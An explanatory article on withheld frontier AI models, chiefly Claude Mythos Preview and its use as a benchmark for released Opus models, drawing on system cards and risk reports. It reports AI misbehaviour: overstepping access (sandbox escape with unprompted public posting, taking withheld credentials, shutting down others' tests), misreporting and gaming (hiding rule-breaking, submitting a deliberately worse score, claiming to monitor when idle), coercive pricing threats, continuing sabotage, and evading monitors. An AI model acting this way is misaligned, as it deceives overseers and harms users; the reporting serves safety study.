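# Withheld Frontier AI Models in Safety Documentation

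## What restricted models are and how laboratories document them

A restricted model is a trained AI model that the public cannot use. Its developer may share it with selected partners, keep it for its own staff or shelve it. A generally available model is one that any customer can use through an app or a programming interface, subject to the terms of service. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided not to put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale but still published a full account of its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview was the company's first for a model without a general release. Since then Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have reported safety findings on several restricted models and have judged the models they sell against them.

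The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which is generally available, often compares the model with Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can run directly. On biological risk, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. On a test of planning covert influence operations, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training scored slightly below Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the card. A customer considering Opus 5.5 in September 2026 could run that model but, without vetted access to Mythos 5.1, had to take the Mythos 5.1 results on trust.

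By November, the model used for comparison was even less accessible. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also includes results for an "Internal Model" with no product name. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi takes this to be Model 4, a model in use inside Anthropic.

### Four kinds of restriction

Developers restrict models in four ways:

- They open a model to selected partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity work only.
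- They sell a model to everyone in a guarded form and offer a less guarded form to vetted users. Mythos 5.1 is the less guarded form of Claude Fable 5.1, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains.
- They use a model only inside the laboratory. An example is Model 2, the subject of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).
- They shelve a model after testing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra according to a Reuters report of September 2026.

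How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on these arrangements. Partners and vetted users can speak from experience. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what its predecessor had achieved in scanning the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't give such accounts of a model used only inside its developer unless the developer gives them access.

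Google has used restriction as a short stage before general release. On 30 September 2026 it gave its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to "a set of trusted cyber defenders", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*. The defenders were part of a scheme that Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page describes as a head start for governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications services and similar bodies. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google explained that it was still working on the model's guardrails and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Thirteen days later it opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. It did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, which went to cyber defenders in late October and to a wider paying public on 10 November, according to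 Keverenge's (2026) *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. After such a short delay, outsiders can test the developer's claims themselves, which they cannot do while a model stays restricted.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by its own developer, includes both restricted and publicly available models. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any announcement, and they also use models that are on public sale. Much of the literature counts a system as internally deployed only if the developer alone can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy it too.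 The paper's reason is that a narrower definition would leave out models that do safety-critical work. The broader definition seems more useful for assessing danger, because a model with access to the code that trains its successors poses much the same risk whether or not it is also on sale.

### What the tests measure

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two Anthropic tests that illustrate the difference. In the capability test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. For the propensity test, Anthropic wrote more than 1,800 scenarios set in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which it had deliberately weakened.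 Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for the original Mythos 5, even though Anthropic's models became better at hacking across these releases.

An alignment assessment is the set of tests and reviews a developer uses to judge a model's propensities. Its main weakness is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Part of the drop from 39% to 3.1% could therefore be due to models suspecting a test. Anthropic also examines a model's internal activity for unstated awareness,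 and it draws on monitoring during training and records of internal use. The problem is probably worse for restricted models, because evidence about them comes from the developer and the few others it gives access to, whereas a generally available model soon builds up a record of ordinary use by people with no stake in how it looks.

Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and access rules placed around a model, as distinct from its trained behaviour. A configuration is a model offered with a particular set of safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two configurations of the same model. In Fable, automatic filters block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks such as writing exploits. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. A Fable customer who tried to repeat Anthropic's riskier tests would therefore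 be measuring a different model on some of the questions. The vulnerability scores above have a similar limitation, since Anthropic switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards to obtain its 81.3%. Testing without safeguards is the right way to learn what a model can do, but the resulting score is weak evidence of what a customer could get out of it.

Access rules can also be looser than the word "restricted" suggests. Any company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without the vetting that direct access requires.

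A snapshot is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. Unless it states otherwise, Anthropic reports results for the final snapshot of Mythos Preview, but some of the behaviour described in the model's alignment assessment comes from earlier ones. Test results can depend heavily on which snapshot the tester receives. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model, according to thezvi. METR's findings on AI research therefore apply directly only to that early version.

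Developers also test a "helpful-only" version, which they train to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Testers use it because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card describes it as a version "which does not include any safeguards", while the Opus 5.5 card describes it as a variant "with reduced safety training". The later description is clearer because the difference lies in how Anthropic trained the model as well as in the filters around it. A high score for a helpful-only version shows what someone might extract if every protection failed, but it doesn't show how the finished model behaves.

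### The documents and who writes them

The developer writes all the main documents. A system card reports the capabilities, safety tests and release decision for one model, or for two configurations of it. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, and the one for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long. Outside testers, including government bodies, examined Mythos Preview for cybersecurity, weapons and loss-of-control risks, but Anthropic itself incorporated their results into its overall assessment.

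Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the risk from all its models together. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, calls for these reports. The August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. The report also has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, so it is the natural place to look for a model that has no system card.

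When Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, the RSP requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model's capabilities and propensities change the earlier analysis. In practice, Anthropic does this in the system card, taking the earlier case as given and assessing which of its claims the new model weakens. thezvi likes this format but fears that it lets a developer dismiss each small change in turn and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible.

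When the baseline is restricted, this format can also make much of the published case for a model that anyone can buy depend on work about models that almost nobody outside the developer could run. The Opus 5.5 card, for example, refers the reader to Anthropic's August risk report for its overall view of misalignment risk. The misalignment chapter of that report fills nearly sixty pages before its appendix, and the section on models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2 takes up about one of them. Mythos 5 was open only to vetted users, and Model 2 was unreleased.

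An incident report describes specific things that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers four types of behaviour, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a token or fee that protected some data. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used a police department's online form to send a tip about a homicide, claiming "I may have information regarding this case". Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and much of the detail, partly at their request. On the same day, US officials said that they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. Whether to report the incidents publicly is still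 largely the company's choice.

Incident reports can change the conclusions of the other documents. In the Fable 5.1 card of 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change that ordinary test scores had not prompted. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, which the August risk report had already discussed.

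Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. They propose that developers disclose, among other things, how each internal model relates to the ones on sale, such as whether it belongs to the same family or is a fine-tuned variant. Without this information, a reader cannot tell how much a result for one model should count as evidence about another. Charnock and colleagues would limit public disclosure to summaries and send sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

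### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had withheld a model seven years earlier. On 14 February 2019, it presented GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company said that it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. It released a smaller version with 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was about 8% of the full model's 1,558 million.

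In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with what it called a staged release, a series of larger and larger versions leading up to the full model. It next released a version about a quarter of the full size, then one of 774 million parameters in August. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model, as MIT Technology Review reported at the time. OpenAI also published a report on what it had learned. It judged both the staging and the partnerships worth repeating, and credited them with a better understanding of how people might misuse GPT-2. In its six-month update, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider. It released the full model in November 2019.

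In 2019, OpenAI watched how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2 to decide whether the largest was safe to release. In their 2026 cards, laboratories often do the reverse, using findings about a restricted model to help justify selling another. Outsiders could also eventually check OpenAI's account of GPT-2, because OpenAI released the largest version.

Staged release did not catch on. The harms OpenAI had feared never appeared, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that this was partly because alternatives had already become available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staging had not been particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, though she thought it might set a precedent. Developers instead began testing models, adding protections and then releasing them, and system cards became part of that routine. OpenAI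 offered GPT-3 through a programming interface, which let it keep the model on its own servers and cut off abusive users. It could do neither with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Meta, however, released its LLaMA models openly.

In April 2026, Anthropic revived the practice of withholding models, on the ground that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. It came with far more documentation than GPT-2 had. The cases that followed raise three questions. Does a developer use the comparison with a restricted model to set a safety threshold, to reassure customers, or to warn of what is coming? What does withholding change if the developer's own staff still use the model every day? Who besides the developer can check?

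## Claude Mythos Preview, a full system card for a withheld model

Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before widespread internal use, a step no earlier Claude model had gone through. Early signs in training had pointed to very strong general capabilities, and the company worried that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developer intends, could do damage from inside Anthropic's systems.

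Anthropic had let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready, even in coding tools that let a model act with little supervision. With Claude Mythos Preview, it kept the first usable version out of those tools for a day and gave it only to a small group. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real internal coding requests and looked for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities. They also pressed the model to steal its own weights (the trained parameters) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

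The model refused to help with either theft. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning a consistent hidden aim behind the model's actions, and recommended going ahead. However, they noticed that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out secret side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not or by submitting proofs it knew were wrong. Research leaders lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

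The review missed the worst behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring later internal use. The company gives several reasons. Very long working sessions are hard to simulate with automated testers, and rare behaviour shows up only in large samples. A small group cannot reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, and a one-day deadline draws attention to blatant failures. Internal use was therefore the first thorough test of how Mythos Preview behaved with wide access. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it with rehearsals and more realistic tests.

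Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to give the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The company published the system card on 7 April and urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

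### Reasons for withholding and for publishing

The case for withholding the model rests largely on cybersecurity. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, scored 67%. In an earlier test, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a formal version of that test, although this version left out some of the browser's defences.

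Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks lacked active defenders. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. That is alarming, but the tests provide little evidence about attacks on well-defended networks.

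In a footnote, Anthropic states that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card's RSP chapter covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, while cybersecurity has a separate chapter. Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low overall, and thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The company therefore chose to withhold a model that the RSP would have allowed it to release.

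Anthropic published the card anyway because it wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing the next generally available models and their safeguards. Limited access reduces many misuse risks, but the company still ran the alignment assessment to the standard it sets for a full public release. It soon used the detailed results as a baseline for assessing Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

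### How Anthropic assessed alignment

Anthropic's first source of evidence was the model's use in ordinary work. Staff who used the final model complained most often that it kept trying when it should have stopped at an obstacle and asked. An automated search of internal usage records found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. Small trials with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. Evidence from real work is valuable because it gives the model few cues that suggest a test, but the rates above include only what the monitoring caught.

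The second source was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records from this stage, used Opus 4.6 to summarise them and rate how worrying they were, and had researchers read a selection. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get past network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. More broadly, the review flagged attempts to gain extra access in about 0.2% of episodes. Any deceptive or very surprising actions the researchers saw were roughly aimed at finishing the task.

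The automated behavioural audit was the broadest test. Anthropic wrote about 1,150 scenarios, mostly by hand, and had two investigator models pursue each one, which gave about 2,300 sessions per model tested. The investigator plays the user, writes the instructions and can fake the results of the tested model's tool calls. It can also rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of separate conversations. A judge model then scores the behaviour on several dozen measures, including deception, cooperation with misuse and reckless use of tools. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added sessions with real tools on isolated computers, some of which held copies of its own code.

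The two investigators were a version of Opus 4.6 with fewer guardrails and Mythos Preview itself, which was used because it proved far better at drawing out concerning behaviour. Each investigator also acted as judge, so Mythos Preview was partly judging its own behaviour. Anthropic checked for favouritism by comparing the two sets of scores. There was no measure on which one judge rated Mythos Preview significantly worse than an earlier model while the other rated it significantly better. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, but two Claude models could share a blind spot. A separate test with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, partly addresses that concern because models from Google and OpenAI helped to score it. An earlier version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top of the models in that test.

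In the adversarial tests, misuse attempts succeeded less than half as often with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, and deception-related behaviour also fell by more than half. In a separate simulation of work on live systems, where time pressure and the absence of a supervisor encouraged shortcuts, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time.

Outside testers got less flattering results, all from earlier versions of the model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, had one of these versions compete with Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at running vending machines. The instructions said that only the most profitable competitors would continue operating. Mythos Preview made a rival dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the rival's prices. Neither of the other models did this. Anthropic said it regretted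 being unable to give Andon Labs the final model.

Another partner, unnamed in the card, tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The model never did so unprompted. The partner then gave it records of work in which the sabotage had already begun. One checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its actions did not match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. This situation would be rare in real use, since the model would have to start the sabotage itself. The mismatch between reasoning and actions still matters because a developer who reads a model's reasoning to catch sabotage would have missed more of it than with Opus 4.6.

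Finally, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity using a technique that picks out patterns, called features, which correspond to concepts such as concealment or risky code. It also trained a version of the model to describe its internal activity in ordinary language, though these descriptions can contain invented details. To test whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers strengthened or weakened it and observed what changed. In one experiment on an earlier version, strengthening patterns linked to calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while strengthening patterns linked to caution had the opposite effect.

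Anthropic also used these methods to measure unstated evaluation awareness, and reports that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in "about 29%" of transcripts from the audit. This figure depends on what counts as a transcript. It matches the share of individual conversations with signs of unstated awareness (28.7%). Awareness of any kind, stated or not, appeared in 7.6% of single turns, while a majority of full sessions contained some unstated awareness. The investigator sometimes discusses the test openly near the end of a session, which may partly explain the result for full sessions. In real internal coding work, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of awareness.

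Anthropic had not applied this method to Opus 4.6, so the card doesn't show whether unstated awareness rose. To test whether awareness was improving the scores, researchers weakened the relevant patterns in an earlier version of Mythos Preview and ran a similar audit. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse, but stayed below the level of an unmodified Opus 4.6. This is decent evidence that the improvement over Opus 4.6 is real, although the researchers could not know how much awareness remained.

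| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Version of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software flaws | 83% | 67% | Final |
| Success of attempted misuse | Less than half the Opus 4.6 rate | Already very low | Final |
| Refusing, usually in part, to help with AI safety research | 18% | 12% | Final |
| Completing a secret side task unnoticed | 4–5% | 0–3% | Final |
| Continuing sabotage already under way | 12%, later 7% | 3% | Two earlier checkpoints |
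| Mentioning a possible test, unprompted | 12% | 0% | Earlier |
| Telling tests from real use when asked | 78% | 76% | Earlier |
| Unstated evaluation awareness in the audit | About 29% | Not measured | Not specified |

### Early snapshots and the final model

Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use. Nearly all of them, and all of the most severe, involved earlier versions:

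- In a test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, and then, without anyone asking, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.
- It obtained passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it.
- It published internal technical material against the wishes of the employee it was working for.
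- A researcher asked it to stop one test, and it shut down similar tests belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful.
- In a few cases it broke a rule and then hid the evidence. In one, it had seen an answer it was not supposed to use, and it made its own answer look less certain to avoid suspicion.

The internal analysis found that features linked to concealment and manipulation were active while the model covered its tracks, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was aware of its deception. Anthropic also believes that the model was always trying to finish the assigned task and that no version was pursuing a separate hidden goal.

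Some outside pilot users also had these earlier versions. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky they were when it first deployed them. It then changed the training, in part by adding tasks that penalised a model for extending its own access or destroying things to get around a problem. It reports no severe incident of the same kind with the final model, which still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. But the final model has a shorter record than the earlier versions, because it came later and only six weeks passed between the first internal use of any version and publication.

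Anthropic also says that it has not seen similar "attempts at deception" from the final model, but this is hard to accept in full given an example elsewhere in the card. During a test of AI research skills, the final model found the correct answers and used them to build several solutions with unfairly high accuracy. It then submitted one of the less accurate ones because a near-perfect score would look suspicious. A comment in the task's code suggested that the designers expected models to find this shortcut, so the model had some reason to think it was allowed. The stakes were also much lower than in the earlier incidents. Still, the model was trying to mislead whoever read its score, and Anthropic calls the pattern concerning.

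### How the best-aligned model can carry the most risk

Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview is its best-aligned model to date on essentially every measure, and also that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it has released. The company compares it to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the skilled guide takes them on harder climbs.

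The two claims are compatible because alignment scores mostly measure how often a model misbehaves, whereas risk also depends on how much people use the model and how much damage each failure does. Suppose that a company gives an older model 10,000 tasks a month. It misbehaves in 4 of them, and each failure costs £1,000, so the expected cost is £4,000. A newer model misbehaves half as often, in 2 tasks out of 10,000. Because it is so useful, staff give it 30,000 tasks, which produces 6 failures. It also has more access and more skill, so each failure costs £5,000. The expected cost is now £30,000, or seven and a half times as much, from a model that is twice as well behaved. (These numbers are invented.)

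Anthropic says its staff gave Mythos Preview wider access than earlier models and checked on it less often. Because the model is skilled at hacking, it can do more harm when it ignores a restriction. Its methods are also harder for an ordinary user to follow, so a failure may go unnoticed for longer. The system card gives many failure rates but describes the growth in use and access only in words, so outsiders can't work out how much the risk rose.

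According to Anthropic, every version of Mythos Preview that it used, including those behind the severe incidents, looked safer than Opus 4.6 on tests that isolate a model's propensities. Those versions may have misbehaved less often, and greater use and skill may explain the incidents. But in its discussion of the audit, Anthropic also attributes some of the increase in incidents to "incrementally worse behavior" in earlier versions, which is in tension with that explanation. Either way, good scores did not predict the incidents that occurred when Anthropic put the model to work, and much of the evidence that the final version is better aligned is the same kind of score.

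### The Alignment Risk Update

Alongside the card, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses what a misaligned Mythos Preview could do and concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". The assessment focuses on use inside Anthropic, where the model writes code, generates data and carries out research. It sets aside dangers from outside use because the model is not generally available. Withholding the model therefore did little to reduce the risks the document covers.

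The update examines six ways the model could cause serious harm. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, either a little at a time or in a few important places. It could leave hidden weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models. It could also copy its weights to a computer outside the company or run unauthorised copies of itself inside it. For each, Anthropic asks how likely the model is to try and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security.

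Anthropic rates every protective factor in its summary of these routes as either "weak" or "moderate". It reaches its verdict of "very low" by combining several imperfect protections. This is reasonable if the protections fail independently, but they overlap. The model seems bad at keeping secrets, which is one reason to think it has no hidden goals, and Anthropic also relies on this weakness to argue that monitoring would catch an attempt. If the model were better at secrecy than the tests suggest, both arguments would be weaker.

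Anthropic also admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It does not think they created significant danger with this model, but says the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". The error it describes most fully was a technical mistake that let the scoring software access the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, mostly in office tasks and computer use. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They try not to reward or punish a model for what it contains, because doing so may teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic does not know how much the mistake changed the model. The same mistake affected the training of Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models would not reveal the effect.

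The monitoring had gaps too. The model twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage of the monitoring system flagged the incidents, but the second did not pass them on to a researcher. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. The best attack strategy a human devised escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to discover such a strategy by itself. The company's defence thus depends partly on the model not knowing how the monitoring works, so it removed the details from the public version.

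Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it. The 7 April edition said that the company would need to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so". The 10 April edition kept the warning but claimed only "an achievable path to significant improvement", and only for "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified in Mythos Preview". The note on changes describes this as a clarification that the passage does not cover all future alignment risks.

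The revision weakens the claim. It covers only the kinds of failure Anthropic has already seen, and in it Anthropic promises improvement, whereas in the first edition it had promised that risks could stay low. Someone who read only the first edition would have got a more reassuring view of future models than Anthropic was prepared to defend. Another correction clarified that Anthropic had tested one key component of its training-monitoring system against attack, not the full system. Neither change altered the verdict on Mythos Preview.

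### Whether a clean assessment can rule out hidden goals

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that assessments like this one are weak evidence against coherent misalignment. A model with a consistent hidden goal would have good reason to behave well whenever it might be under test, so a capable deceiver could produce the same results as an aligned model.

A clean assessment is more reassuring if a deceptive model would be unlikely to pass it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance before testing that a model has a hidden goal, and that an aligned model always passes. A clean result lowers that chance to about 9% if a model with a hidden goal would pass 90% of the time, but to about 1% if it would pass only 10% of the time. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether Mythos Preview could conceal a hidden goal throughout testing if it had one.

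Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos Preview probably could not hide a coherent misaligned goal, meaning one that would influence most of what the model does. The company considers this kind of misalignment more dangerous than misalignment that appears only in particular situations, but also easier to find, because the model would have to hide it almost everywhere. A single slip in its written reasoning or in weeks of real work could reveal it. Anthropic also argues that training would probably have left signs of such a goal, and that earlier models made in a similar way do not seem to have had one. It gives this last argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was so large.

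The secrecy tests offer some support. When Anthropic told recent models to protect a password, none could do so reliably through a long conversation. In an environment adapted from one that Redwood built, Mythos Preview completed a secret side task in 69 of 200 trials, and the current monitor flagged 93% of those successes. On another test, Mythos Preview completed such tasks unnoticed about 4% of the time while writing out long reasoning, compared with almost zero for earlier models.

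Anthropic acknowledges that these results have limits. In each test the secret was in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to hide than a goal acquired in training. A model with a hidden goal might also fail on purpose, since a poor score on a secrecy test makes it look safe. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping the password and at performing an action at a very low rate, another skill useful for avoiding detection. Anthropic calls this surprising but doubts that the model could have planned such a believable failure without leaving traces in its reasoning. The company claims only "moderate" confidence that the model would not attempt any of the six routes to harm.

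That seems about right for the model as tested, but the argument will weaken as models get better at keeping secrets. Redwood's objection is strongest against the audit alone, since real use and monitoring give a deceptive model many more chances to slip. Anthropic's experience supports this view. In its latest exercise, it trained a model to put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed the problem, but the monitoring used for everyday work caught it. Audits had succeeded in earlier exercises, but Anthropic had tried hard to hide the flaw in only one of them, and that model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was far less capable than Mythos Preview.

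## Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released models measured against a withheld one

On 16 April 2026, nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that a chart in the announcement placed Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.6 and rival models from OpenAI and Google on several benchmarks, but behind Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic again compares the new model with Mythos Preview, which almost nobody outside the company can use.

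Anthropic uses Mythos Preview in three ways in these cards. It treats the model as a ceiling for capability, so that it can apply the limits it found in Mythos Preview to any less capable model. It uses Mythos Preview as the standard for alignment, because it considers it the best-aligned model it has trained. It also applies Mythos Preview's risk rating to the released models. How much each comparison proves depends on Anthropic's earlier conclusions about Mythos Preview, which differ between weapons, hacking and misalignment.

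### A ceiling for capability

Anthropic did much less testing on Opus 4.8 because it had already tested Mythos Preview, a stronger model. It had decided that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, drawing on red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests, reasoning that a weaker model could not cross a threshold that Mythos Preview had not crossed. It also did no dedicated red teaming on chemical weapons, and treats the earlier findings on Mythos Preview as an upper bound.

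Anthropic took the same approach to automated AI research. Instead of repeating its staff survey for Opus 4.8, it used an index of general capability adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. These scores are based on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi notes that Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the index's trend line, with Mythos Preview above it.

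Anthropic also collected examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of a human researcher, from about 5,600 sessions of internal use. In one, a user asked the model to monitor proposed code changes until they passed their tests. The model repeatedly claimed to be monitoring them when nothing was running. After a second correction, it wrote itself a rule about this, then broke the rule several times.

A ceiling argument works only if the new model is weaker in every respect that matters. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the automated biology tests:

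- In a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the checks of DNA-synthesis companies, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview had taken, and says it doesn't rely on this test for decisions about thresholds.
- In a test of predicting how well RNA sequences would perform a function, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic replies that anyone using such predictions would make only the most promising sequences. It therefore added a score for the top 5%, on which Mythos Preview got 0.214 and Opus 4.8 got −0.029.

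Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic introduced the second RNA score in the same card where it needed one to restore the expected order of the models. The rest of the biology evidence supports the ceiling better. On nine general life-science tasks, Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven, matched it on one and beat it on one.

The threshold also changed after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can stand in for scarce human experts, and weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold therefore requires more substantial help from the model but a lower scale of harm. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes its earlier arguments still hold. They may, but that doesn't follow automatically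 from the finding on Mythos Preview.

### Why the ceiling is not enough for hacking

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity capabilities. A model that is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview could still be too dangerous to release, so the size of the gap and the strength of the safeguards both matter.

The Opus 4.8 card compares the models on several tests. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since fixed, in V8, a program that runs JavaScript. Each model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build an attack. Its score is the average number of capabilities it demonstrates, out of sixteen. The figures below come from the variant in which the testing software prompts a model to use its full budget and finish its work. Anthropic had already used CyberGym and the Firefox test for Mythos Preview. CyberGym gives the model a description of a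 known flaw to reproduce. The Firefox test starts from 50 categories of crash in an old version of the browser and allows five attempts at each.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, capabilities out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox, full working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| Firefox, partial or full exploit | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
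| Harmless responses to harmful requests, programming interface | 97.43% | 97.98% | 97.23% |
| Harmless responses to harmful requests, consumer app | 97.78% | 99.17% | No score |
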